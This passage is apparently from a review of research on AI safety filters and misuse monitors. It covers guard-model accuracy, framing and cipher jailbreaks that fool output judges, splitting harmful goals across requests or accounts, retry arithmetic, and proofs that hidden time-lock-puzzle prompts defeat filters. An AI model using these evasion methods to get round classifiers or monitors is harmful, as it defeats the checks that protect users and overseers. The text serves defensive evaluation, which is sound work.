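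### Ten guard models on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The best model overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2-5B was only 6.5 points lower on the new prompts. Young suggests that some guards may have been trained on the public prompts, a problem known as contamination, but acknowledges that the test can't prove it.

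Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 93% of the new prompts were harmful, compared with 62% of the public ones, so a guard that rarely flags anything would lose accuracy on the new set even if it were equally good at both. Llama Guard 3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. But its published totals imply that it caught 21% or 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so its gap nearly disappears. Qwen3Guard's does not. It caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and somewhere between 29% and 36% of the new ones. (The ranges allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.)

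The new prompts were also harder. Many of the public ones ask for something harmful outright, while many of the new ones present the request as business or research, in styles that Young expected to work. Separating the effects of newness and difficulty would require testing unpublished blunt requests and public requests reworded in professional language. Contamination would be the more likely explanation if Qwen3Guard failed on the unpublished blunt requests, and the professional framing would be more likely if it failed only on the reworded public ones.

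Some of the labels are also debatable. In one example, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a company's database of suppliers. This could be the start of a fraud, but many content policies would allow the question, and a guard following such a policy should pass it.

Granite's small loss is less impressive because its accuracy started at only 56.2%. It caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and got about a third of the harmless ones wrong. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Young proposes making generalisation the main measure of a guard. Accuracy on the new prompts, reported separately for harmful and harmless ones, would be a better measure, because a guard that guessed at random would have no generalisation gap.

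Both of these studies tested how well filters classify prompts, not outputs. The evidence on answers is thinner, but it includes some better-controlled experiments.

### The same answer in another style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each of 100 answers, half of them unsafe, as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People then labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time. The table gives the share of unsafe answers that each classifier missed.

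| Classifier | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The test used 50 unsafe answers, so each one accounts for two percentage points. HarmBench's classifier missed six of the originals and 18 of the stories, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. WildGuard's misses rose from one to six, which could more easily be due to chance. Llama Guard 3 missed no more of the stories than of the originals, but it wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless stories, up from 12% of the harmless originals.

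A larger weakness appeared when Eiras and colleagues put harmless text before and after each answer. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four filters on the unaltered answers, then missed all 50 unsafe answers. This resembles the dilution that defeated the Stable Diffusion filter, where harmless scenery could outweigh a forbidden detail.

Rewriting an answer might also change its content, even if people give it the same label. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by leaving every answer unchanged and adding a short fixed text before or after it. They tested eight automatic judges on 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals. Text that presented the answer as educational reversed 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct "unsafe" verdicts (34 of 277). No addition reversed more than 1.2% of the verdicts of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's reasoning guard, and its verdicts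 changed slightly more often than that when it was given the same text twice.

Llama Guard 4's errors were consistent. When Zhou and colleagues ran it three times on each text, 11.9% of the verdicts were wrong every time, so repeating the check and taking the majority verdict would barely help. The educational framing reversed about a third of the verdicts on privacy and disinformation but none on malware and hacking, possibly because a sentence of framing blends into prose more easily than into computer code.

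Style does not explain all of this, because calling an answer educational makes a claim about its purpose. Additions that made no new claim, such as a disclaimer or moral commentary, reversed only 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts. A filter that should block dangerous instructions whatever their stated purpose needs to resist both kinds of addition, but false context was clearly the bigger problem for Llama Guard 4.

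### Arabic answers

A filter can treat the same request differently depending on its language. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama Guard 3 the same requests for misinformation in eight languages. It flagged 42.6% of them in English, 50.3% in Urdu and 9.1% in Igbo. This test also used prompts rather than outputs, but the parallel translations make language the most likely cause of the differences. The Urdu result also shows that English isn't always the best-protected language.

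In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) tested guards on model outputs. Experts labeled 1,440 answers from three Arabic language models, 610 of them as unsafe. The researchers then compared three guards and a majority vote of the three. The last column of the table is calculated from the other published figures.

| Guard | Correct overall | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers wrongly flagged |
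|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | 84.7% | 89.0% | 18.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.3% | 23.4% | 3.9% |
| PolyGuard | 59.0% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Majority vote of the three | 67.8% | 28.5% | 3.4% |
| Calling every answer safe | 57.6% | 0% | 0% |

PolyGuard's 59.0% looks less respectable when compared with the last row. The vote did badly because two of its three members rarely flagged anything, so most of the unsafe answers that Qwen3Guard caught got only one vote. Blocking an answer whenever any of the three flagged it would have caught at least 89.0% of the unsafe answers, but also blocked at least 18.4% of the safe ones.

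Even the 89.0% is probably too high for ordinary use. Abdelnasser and colleagues chose about half of the sample from answers that at least one guard had flagged, so it left out many unsafe answers that every guard missed. Qwen3Guard flagged about 48% of the sample but only 11% of all answers the three models gave. About 9% of the sampled answers that it passed were unsafe. If that share holds for everything it passed, Qwen3Guard caught only about half of all unsafe answers and wrongly flagged about 3% of the safe ones. These estimates are rough because the sample also gave each harm category equal weight.

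The benchmark's prompts cover formal Arabic and five regional varieties, but the models answered in formal Arabic 98.5% of the time. The benchmark therefore barely tests how guards handle answers in regional varieties such as Moroccan Arabic.

The guards also did not judge English versions of the same answers, so some of their misses may have nothing to do with language. The table implies an F1 of about 36 for Llama Guard 4 and 83 for Qwen3Guard. In Manohararajah and Thangarasa's test on English answers, Llama Guard 4 scored 68.1 and a smaller Qwen3Guard scored 83.7. The two sets of answers differ in more than language, but the comparison suggests that Arabic hurt Llama Guard 4 much more than Qwen3Guard.

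### From photographs to generated pictures

Many image filters used on generated pictures were trained on photographs. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *UnsafeBench*, using about 10,000 labelled images, half from the web and half from a gallery of AI-generated pictures. They tested two detectors trained on photographs. On sexual images, NSFW_Detector's F1 fell from 0.783 on web images to 0.678 on generated ones, and NudeNet's fell from 0.650 to 0.596. The original Stable Diffusion filter's F1 fell from 0.833 to 0.727, even though it was built to check generated pictures. MultiHeaded, a detector trained on generated pictures, scored higher on those (0.815) than on web images (0.692).

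These opposite changes are good evidence that the source of the training images matters. But Q16, which also learned from photographs, did better on generated shocking images (0.836, up from 0.630), though worse on generated violence (0.612, down from 0.693). F1 also depends on the share of unsafe images in each set, so small differences between the two halves mean little.

Many of the missed pictures were in an artistic style or were grids of small pictures. To test whether these features caused the misses, Qu and colleagues took 17 photographs that the detectors had classified correctly and made 153 versions of them, some with an increasingly strong oil-painting style and others in increasingly large grids. Accuracy generally fell as the changes became stronger. It could not have risen, because the detectors had classified every original correctly, but a decline that grows with the size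 of the change is hard to explain by chance.

Newer image generators also change what filters receive, because they can follow more prompts. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced garbled pictures 80% of the time for a set of complicated unsafe prompts. The safety classifier rightly labelled almost all of these pictures safe. Five newer generators built on language models produced garbled pictures at most 4.5% of the time. With a set of unsafe prompts in Chinese, two versions of Stable Diffusion produced no unsafe pictures, while VILA-U, one of the newer models, produced them about 24% of the time. A company that switches to a newer generator may therefore send its filter far more harmful pictures, even if its users don't change their behaviour.

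Research on the related task of telling AI-made pictures from human-made ones suggests that developers will have to keep updating image classifiers. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) describes detectors that seem reliable on familiar generators but miss many pictures from newer ones. Leng and colleagues retrained detectors on pictures from newer generators, which helped with those generators but much less with others.

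### How much the remedies help

Broader training data has produced the largest measured gains, mostly on the kind of material the developers added. In Majhi and colleagues' tests, Gemma-2B's F1 on the five unseen collections rose from 0.795 to 0.997 when its training data included examples from them, so the higher score does not measure performance on unseen collections. Widening the filter's policy can matter as much. The first two versions of Llama Guard flagged 4.2% and 6.1% of the English misinformation requests, and the third flagged 42.6%. Khan and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to a new category for defamation.

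How much a filter gains from new data also depends on its underlying model. Qu and colleagues trained three classifiers on their photographs and generated pictures, then tested them on images held back from the same collection and on five outside datasets. The averages here are simple means of the five published scores, and the paper reports somewhat higher averages for two of the methods.

| Method | F1, same collection | Average F1, outside datasets |
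|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier on CLIP embeddings | 0.859 | 0.70 |
| CLIP with learned text prompts | 0.687 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned LLaVA, a vision-language model | 0.844 | 0.81 |

The simple classifier did best on familiar images and worst on unfamiliar ones, so a developer who tested only on held-out images would have picked the wrong method. The team did not train a version without the generated pictures, so we can't tell how much those pictures contributed.

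Translation is a cheap way to broaden the data, but the evidence that it works is weak. PolyGuard's developers used machine translation to cover 17 languages, and PolyGuard caught 6.7% of the unsafe Arabic answers. The filter may have other faults, so this doesn't prove that translated data is useless. Translation models are also known to refuse some harmful texts, which leaves milder examples over-represented. When Abdelnasser and colleagues translated their own prompts into regional Arabic, they detected 157 refusals and obtained translations for all but two by retrying or using another model.

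Training on paraphrases has better support, since Anthropic's classifiers became more robust when their training data included more rewordings and other transformations. Neither Eiras and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tried the obvious next experiment, retraining a guard on restyled answers. But for judges that follow written instructions, Zhou and colleagues found a fix that needs no retraining. When a token refusal came before the harmful text, GPT-4o-mini reversed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts under a general grading instruction, but 1.7% under a shorter one that told it to ignore tone and grade only the usable harmful content. The general instruction had already warned about this case, so a warning alone was not enough.

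Larger guards are not reliably better. Young found that the smaller model had higher accuracy in two families, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3. The Llama Guard 3 models differed mainly in how readily they flagged a prompt. The version with 1 billion parameters caught 57.6% of harmful prompts but wrongly flagged about 36% of harmless ones, while the 8-billion version caught 21.8% and wrongly flagged about 3%. The gap between the two rates was about 22 percentage points for the smaller model and 19 for the larger, so they were about equally good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. For pictures, GPT-4V, a large general model, performed almost as well on generated images (overall F1 of 0.707) as on web images (0.712), but in 2024 it took 50 minutes and about $20 to check 1,000 images.

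A filter can also abstain when its confidence is low and pass the case to a slower model or a person. This helps only if its confidence is low on the cases it gets wrong. Majhi and colleagues sent every prompt that scored within 0.15 of the threshold, about a fifth of the unfamiliar prompts, to a second model. This raised F1 only from 0.435 to 0.573, because most of the missed attacks had scored too low to be sent. The second model alone caught 97.5% of the attacks, but it also flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts. Its training data may also have included the collections that the team withheld from the word-count classifiers.

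A score near the threshold shows that the evidence is mixed on the features the filter learned, but not whether those features still apply. A filter therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar material, such as the distance between an answer's embedding and the nearest training examples. Yang and colleagues' system does something similar for prompts. Such a check would also flag harmless answers in rare languages or unusual formats. If it flagged 2% of harmless answers and the filter blocked them all, the filter would wrongly block 40 times as many as one with a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Sending them to a slower guard would be far less disruptive, if that guard had been trained on different data.

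## Harm that cannot be recognised from a single answer

Retraining can teach a filter to recognise a harmful answer written in Arabic or as a story, because the harm is still in the text. But a filter that receives only one answer at a time can't recognise harm that depends on the prompt or on other answers, however good its training. A convention set in the prompt can give an innocent-looking answer a second meaning, and an acceptable answer can be one part of something forbidden.

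One harmless example illustrates both. Suppose two parents run a family chatbot that has access to their calendar and messages. They are planning a surprise party for their daughter, and an output filter blocks any answer that would reveal the party.

### A code set in the prompt

The daughter tells the chatbot to describe all family plans as recipes, with people as vegetables and rooms as pots. The chatbot writes, "Put the carrots and leeks in the big pot at six." She understands this to mean her cousins will be waiting in the living room at six, but someone who hasn't seen her prompt would read it as an instruction for making soup.

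Suppose the chatbot writes that sentence 1,000 times, 999 times for cooks and once for the daughter. A filter that receives only the sentence gives it the same score every time, so it blocks all 1,000 or none. Even if it blocked at random, it would block answers to the cooks and to the daughter at the same rate, so recall equals the false-positive rate for this sentence. More training could improve the filter's estimate of how often the sentence is code, but the filter still couldn't identify which of the 1,000 uses was the coded one.

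Testers have used the same idea against Anthropic's 2025 classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers got models to replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, and that some of the answers made no sense without the prompt. Many disguises are weaker. For example, anyone can decode an answer in a standard computer encoding without knowing what the user asked, so a filter can learn to recognise it.

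### Acceptable pieces of a forbidden whole

The daughter could also manage without a code. She could ask which evening her parents have kept free, how many chairs they have borrowed, and when the bakery closes on Saturday. Her parents would happily let the chatbot tell a visitor any one of these things, but together the answers reveal the party.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call this a mosaic prompt. They write the forbidden whole as

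$$w = S(e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_n)$$

where e₁ to eₙ are permitted pieces and S is the structure that joins them. A filter that passes each piece makes no error, because the policy permits each piece. Even a perfect classifier would therefore let the daughter find out. Her parents could add the bakery's closing time to the forbidden list, but then nobody in the family could ask when to buy bread.

The user has to know S or get it from somewhere. Glukhov and colleagues give an extreme case in which the pieces are single letters. A user who knows which letters to ask for, and in which order, already has the text. Mosaics are most useful to someone who understands how the parts fit together but lacks some of them.

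A weak AI model can supply some of that understanding. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), a small model without safeguards split up difficult questions, sent the parts to a stronger model and combined the replies. The test used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse and weak models get wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly, and at most 18.7% under the conventional jailbreaks tested. Splitting the questions raised this to 45.3% with an existing method and 50.6% with an improved one.

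Refusals counted as wrong answers, so the jump from 1.3% overstates how much GPT-5 helped. If the questions had four options each, like those they were based on, random guessing would have scored about 25%. GPT-4.1 also did worse on harmless questions that it did not refuse when they were split into parts than when they were asked whole.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

Disguising a request or an answer gives the model extra work, and the answer is often worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They took questions with known answers, mainly in mathematics and biology, and made models refuse them. In one version, they reworded maths problems to be about bombs. To check that the rewording hadn't made the problems harder, they also wrote a version about harmless things like unicorns and kept only the questions the model answered correctly in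 that form.

Let A be the model's accuracy without any refusals or jailbreak, and let A′ be its accuracy on the questions it answers when jailbroken. The jailbreak tax is

$$\text{tax} = \frac{A - A'}{A}$$

Across eight kinds of attack, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Some attacks overcame refusals about equally well but had very different taxes, so an attack can get past a refusal without making the answer much worse.

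Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, which cut its score on hard multiple-choice science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, relative drops of 56% and 34%. The real loss is larger, because guessing among four options scores 25%. The model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about half under the second. Neither attack used a code that depended on the prompt, so the effect of that kind of disguise on the model's performance is still unknown.

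With newer models, the penalty looks considerably less useful as an extra layer of defence than these results suggested. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used some kind of cipher, on five Claude models with five sets of harmless biology and science questions. The average penalty was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, but 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting. Better models were also better at decoding, and in transcripts from three of the models, success at decoding correlated closely with success at the task.

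The average also mixes attacks that get past a filter with attacks that don't. Zhu and colleagues tested each jailbreak with 25 harmful biology prompts on the three models protected by Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier. The results show which attacks were likely to get past the classifier and also produced a good answer.

| Kind of attack | Exchanges that got past the classifier | Tax |
|---|---|---|
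| Automated search for weaknesses in the classifier | 92% to 100% | Under 5% |
| Best attack using misleading context | 84% on two of the three models | 10% to 14% |
| Complex ciphers | 52% to 92% | About a third |
| Most other attacks | Close to 0% | Varied |

Ciphers that evaded the classifier still made the answers worse, but an attacker doesn't have to disguise the answer. The automated search, a version of the method published as *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, left the question itself unchanged, and attempts that were better at evading the classifier didn't lead to worse answers. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 25 prompts, so 92% means 23 successes. The difference in lost answer quality between the search and the ciphers is harder to attribute to the small sample.

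The penalty may still matter in long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 95% of the time. If errors are independent, it completes the task 60% of the time. If a disguise lowers its accuracy per step to 88%, that falls to 28%. Consistent with this pattern, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40% in a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 without safeguards worked as an agent. However, an attacker can recover some of the loss by repeating a step. Taking the majority of three independent answers would raise accuracy on that step from 88% to 96%.

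Zhu and colleagues tested only one company's models, and they assume that results on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. They are still right that a safety case should not count on jailbreaks making answers worse unless someone has measured the drop in quality for that model, attack and task.

### Glukhov and colleagues' two results on filtering by meaning

Some researchers have tried to prove that filters must fail. Glukhov and colleagues define a filter as a function that returns permitted text unchanged and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal. They focus on policies based on what a text means, which are harder to apply than a list of banned words.

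Their first result is about programs. Suppose a policy forbids any program that would ever print the word "purple". For any program A, we can write a new program that runs A with its output hidden and then prints "purple". The new program breaks the policy exactly when A finishes. A filter that could always judge such programs correctly could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Rice's theorem extends the argument to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Such properties are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

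Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. A filter can also avoid the problem by blocking every program it can't verify, but this produces many false positives. The same theorem applies to antivirus software, which is still worth having.

Their second result works for texts of limited length. It depends on two assumptions:

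1. The model can apply any reversible transformation g that the user describes, so that it writes g(y) instead of y.
2. If y is forbidden, then g(y) is also forbidden when the user knows how to reverse g.

Under these assumptions, if the filter has no information about which transformations the user can reverse, the only consistent policies permit everything or nothing. To prove this, suppose the policy forbids a text y and permits a text z. Let g be the rule that swaps y and z and leaves every other text alone. A user who knows this rule can ask for g(y), receive z and recover y. By the second assumption, the policy must then forbid z, but it permits z, which is a contradiction.

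This is the most general form of the soup problem, and its generality makes it less threatening than it sounds. To describe the swap of y and z, a user would have to write out y, and someone who can do that doesn't need the model. An attacker therefore needs a rule that works on texts they have never read. Simple rules often produce scrambled text, which a filter can block without understanding it. Subtler rules are harder for the model to follow, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that models make mistakes with them, although software tools can help.

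The second result also covers only filters that judge the answer by itself. Glukhov and colleagues say it would not apply to a filter that also reads the prompt, which may contain the rule. They did not study methods that use a model's internal activations, such as Anthropic's probe.

Glukhov and colleagues have an argument against every kind of output filter. If a filter permits even two different answers, a user can let one stand for yes and the other for no, and learn a forbidden text one bit at a time, as in the game of Twenty Questions. A text of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 8,000 answers. In principle the filter fails completely, though in practice a service that closed each account after 100 such requests would force the user to open 80 accounts. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that companies should treat this as a computer security problem, using measures such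 as access controls and user monitoring.

### Prompts that take too long to open

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* proves its limit on input filters with a cryptographic device called a time-lock puzzle. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make and slow to solve, and using more computers doesn't speed up the solution. The main example is the calculation

$$f(n, r) = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

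where n is the product of two secret primes, p and q, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without the primes, the solver has to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. Each step needs the result of the one before. The maker, who knows the primes, can first reduce the huge exponent to

$$e = 2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1)$$

and then calculate the remainder of rᵉ, which takes far fewer steps.

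With p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, n is 55 and the ten squarings give 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. The shortcut divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 40, which leaves 24, and 2²⁴ divided by 55 also leaves 16. If t were a billion, the solver would need a billion squarings, while the maker's exponent would still be below 40. Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long so that nobody can find them by trial.

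The proof then builds a special model and a source of disguised prompts for it:

1. The sender makes a puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a forbidden request. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, the result looks like random digits.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts makes some of its word choices at random. The sender replaces its random numbers with these digits, and it produces an ordinary-looking prompt.
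3. The special model works back from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

A filter that could tell these prompts from innocent ones could also tell the hidden digits from random ones in less time than it takes to solve the puzzle. The proof relies on the cryptographic assumption that this can't be done. It also needs innocent prompts to be varied enough for their word choices to carry the hidden digits.

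The method depends on the filter having less computing time than the model. The sender picks a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. A filter with as much time as the model could solve it too. The paper argues that anyone with a trusted filter that powerful could use it in place of the model. This is reasonable if the model itself is the danger, but a company that worries mainly about its users might well run a second copy of its model as a filter on the most sensitive subjects, even if that means paying for the computing twice.

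Real filters, including Anthropic's probe-based system, usually have far less computing power than the models they guard. A cascade that runs its more compute-intensive classifier only on exchanges flagged by a lighter first stage wouldn't help against the prompts in the proof, because the first stage wouldn't flag them. The theorem doesn't rule out that a probe could detect these prompts, because it covers only filters without access to the model's internals, and a probe reads the activations of a model that may already have decrypted the request. However, nobody has shown that a probe would detect them.

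Two other versions of the theorem don't need the time gap. They assume that the model holds a secret key. In one, the attacker has the same key, and in the other, the attacker uses a matching public key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter can recognise the disguised prompts, even if it has more computing time than the model. A company is unlikely to plant such a key in its own model, but the result could matter to a business that puts its own filter around a model downloaded from someone it doesn't trust.

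### The barrier for outputs

Those theorems are about prompts, so an output filter could still catch the answer if the model answered a hidden request in plain English. The paper also proves a result about outputs. Given any model M, there is another model M′ and a standard of harm such that the outputs of M′ are harmful by that standard, yet no efficient filter can tell them from the outputs of M. This holds even for filters that read both the prompt and the answer and have more computing time than the model.

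In the proof, the answer's word choices encode a puzzle that would take any efficient filter too long to solve. Whether the answer is harmful depends on what the solved puzzle contains. The paper calls this standard of harm an oracle, and it represents what would happen if somebody acted on the answer. Neither the model nor the filter can consult the oracle when the answer appears.

This fits advice whose harm emerges only when someone follows it, such as the paper's example of an AI-written business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. It is a poor description of a person looking for weapons instructions, because a reader who couldn't solve the puzzle either would learn nothing from the answer.

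The paper describes its constructed models as contrived, but defends them by citing the history of computer security, where weaknesses that seemed artificial have later caused real losses. In 2016, for example, a thief took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network by exploiting a weakness that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

That is a fair reason to take the theorems seriously, but they support a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that safety can't come from filters outside the model. They prove that some models exist for which filters fail. They give no failure rate for any filter in use, and they would remain true if a filter stopped 99.99% of the attacks people try. They also don't rule out defences that make attacks slow and expensive, which is the goal of most practical defences.

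### Reading the whole conversation

An exchange classifier can deal with the daughter's code because it receives her recipe rule along with the answer. Anthropic's bounties provided modest evidence that this helps. The classifier still has to follow the rule, and it is often built from a smaller model than the one it guards. Zhu and colleagues found that better models decode better. This should also apply to classifiers, so developers can probably reduce this weakness by building them from newer models.

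Reading the conversation also helps when it contains every piece of the harmful goal. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, including 582 in which a user split a harmful goal into 3 to 13 innocent-looking requests. They compared monitors using AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In each harmful transcript, they also marked the window from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the goal, and checked whether the monitor's first flag fell inside it.

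The table gives results for split-up requests, with Gemma 4 as the monitor. For each figure in the last two columns, Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold that kept false positives at or below 10%.

| What the monitor judged | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for the aim of the tasks together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
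| The agent's current action, given the conversation so far | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages quoted from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Giving the monitor context reduced the share of conversations it missed from 22% to between 4% and 7%. But it caught most of them even without context, so many of the pieces can't have been entirely harmless on their own. Conversations in which every piece is harmless on its own should be harder to catch.

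Most of the badly timed flags came too early. If the monitor is meant to block harm, an early flag is much better than a late one, but it can also stop people who have done nothing wrong yet. Pramod and colleagues tested this with copies of the harmful conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies.

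A false-positive rate of 10% is 200 times the 0.05% that Anthropic measured in production. A language model wrote the transcripts, and no attacker was trying to fool the monitors, so deliberate misuse would probably be harder to catch.

### Following one user, then many accounts

A user can defeat any monitor that checks one conversation at a time by splitting a harmful question into pieces and asking each in a new conversation. Brown and colleagues' 2025 study measured how much harder this makes detection. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts but 0.60 on the pieces. After training on a fifth of the data, it reached 0.89 on the jailbreaks and only 0.76 on the pieces. The harmless prompts in the test were pieces of biology questions that models answer freely, so the test was harder than finding a harmful question's pieces in everyday traffic.

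Brown and colleagues then gave the monitor a memory. For each user, it kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from a history of up to 400, and a language model judged them together. The AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger general model, Llama 3 70B. Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the latest ones, which a user can push out of memory with small talk. However, they could still raise the false-positive rate substantially by mixing in many harmless questions.

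A memory for each user doesn't help if one person has many accounts. In 2025, attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against thirty targets and gave it small tasks that looked like routine security work. Anthropic found the connection later by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe that case and built a monitor to catch such campaigns while they are happening:

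1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the request into an embedding and puts it in a group with similar requests from any account.
3. When a group has collected enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the worst of them together and decides whether they belong to one campaign.

Most requests never reach the third step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

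The team split cybersecurity exercises among many accounts and hid them in a stream of harmless requests to coding and web agents. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones ten to one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns and wrongly refused 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% and wrongly refused 2.7%. At a hundred to one, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, and each wrongly refused about 1.5% of harmless conversations. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, so attackers may already have obtained part of what they wanted in some of the caught campaigns.

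The advantage is modest, and the trend is worrying because harmful traffic on a popular service is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. The monitor did have an unexpected benefit, which emerged when six testers who knew exactly how it worked attacked it for two months. People looking for a jailbreak reuse versions of the same prompt in different accounts, and the monitor's groups made the repetition visible. Brown and colleagues say that their system doesn't solve the problem, and that someone who works hard enough at varying the pieces can still avoid detection.

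### When a service cannot link accounts

In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to do without account information. They trained one embedding model to place pieces of the same harmful aim close together, even if the pieces have little in common on the surface, such as questions about wires and fertiliser. A second embedding model, which they left unchanged, checks for requests that are close only because harmless users are asking about the same subject. The system caught more than 76% of harmful aims that were not in its training data, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. Attackers who adapted to it succeeded 18% of the time.

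Four months later, a team with the same lead author published a much more pessimistic result. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that any monitor will treat identical-looking requests the same way. Suppose the family chatbot receives the daughter's three questions from three accounts. The accounts may belong to a guest, a neighbour and the baker, or the daughter may have opened all three herself. If the requests look identical in both cases, the monitor must either refuse three innocent people or let the daughter find out. Reading the answers doesn't help, because those would be the same too.

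They turn this into an exact trade-off. Suppose harmless users ask for the same pieces as the attacker, the monitor can't tell the two apart, and the attacker gets one try per piece. Let B be the expected number of harmless requests for those pieces that the monitor blocks, and let D be the number it would have to block to stop every harmful task. The lowest achievable attack success rate, for the task most likely to succeed, is

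$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right)$$

The monitor can stop a task by withholding one necessary piece, so D counts the harmless requests for whichever piece of each task has the fewest. The team's test had 91 tasks made of 365 pieces. If each piece had one harmless request, stopping every task would mean blocking 91 of 365 harmless requests, or 25%. With the 11,393 harmless requests the team collected, it means blocking 1,998, or 17.5%.

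The monitor can do better if harmless users have long-standing accounts and attackers arrive with new ones, because it can trust the old accounts and block the new. Retries destroy this advantage. If each necessary piece has a probability a of getting through on each independent try, and the task needs m pieces, an attacker with R tries per piece succeeds with probability

$$\big[1-(1-a)^R\big]^m$$

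If an attacker needs four pieces of information and each gets past the filter half the time, the chance of getting all four is 6% with one try per piece and 88% with five.

The team allowed each defence to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten defences they tested, including adapted versions of *TwinGate* and of the monitor that groups requests across accounts, either exceeded those limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task the defences had not been trained on, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time with one attempt and every time with two.

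This result differs from the earlier one largely because the two studies used different harmless requests. Most of those used to test *TwinGate* were unrelated to what the attacker wanted, while in the later study a large group of harmless users asked for exactly the same pieces as the attacker. Language models wrote the later study's harmless requests, so their number doesn't show how often real people ask for such pieces.

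That frequency determines how bad the trade-off is. If only one harmless request in 1,000 asks for one of the pieces, blocking 25% of those requests would wrongly block 0.025% of all harmless traffic, half the rate of Anthropic's production system. A company could then use an ordinary filter to block one rare but necessary piece of each dangerous task. The filter would also block the few specialists who need that piece for their work. This approach won't work when every piece is something thousands of people ask for each day, as with much ordinary programming.

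### Suspending accounts

A company can also make repeated attempts harder by closing the accounts of people it suspects. A single flag from one of these monitors is a weak reason to close an account, as is a single block by a filter. If a monitor wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless conversations and its errors are independent, an honest user who has 100 conversations has about a 78% chance of being flagged at least once.

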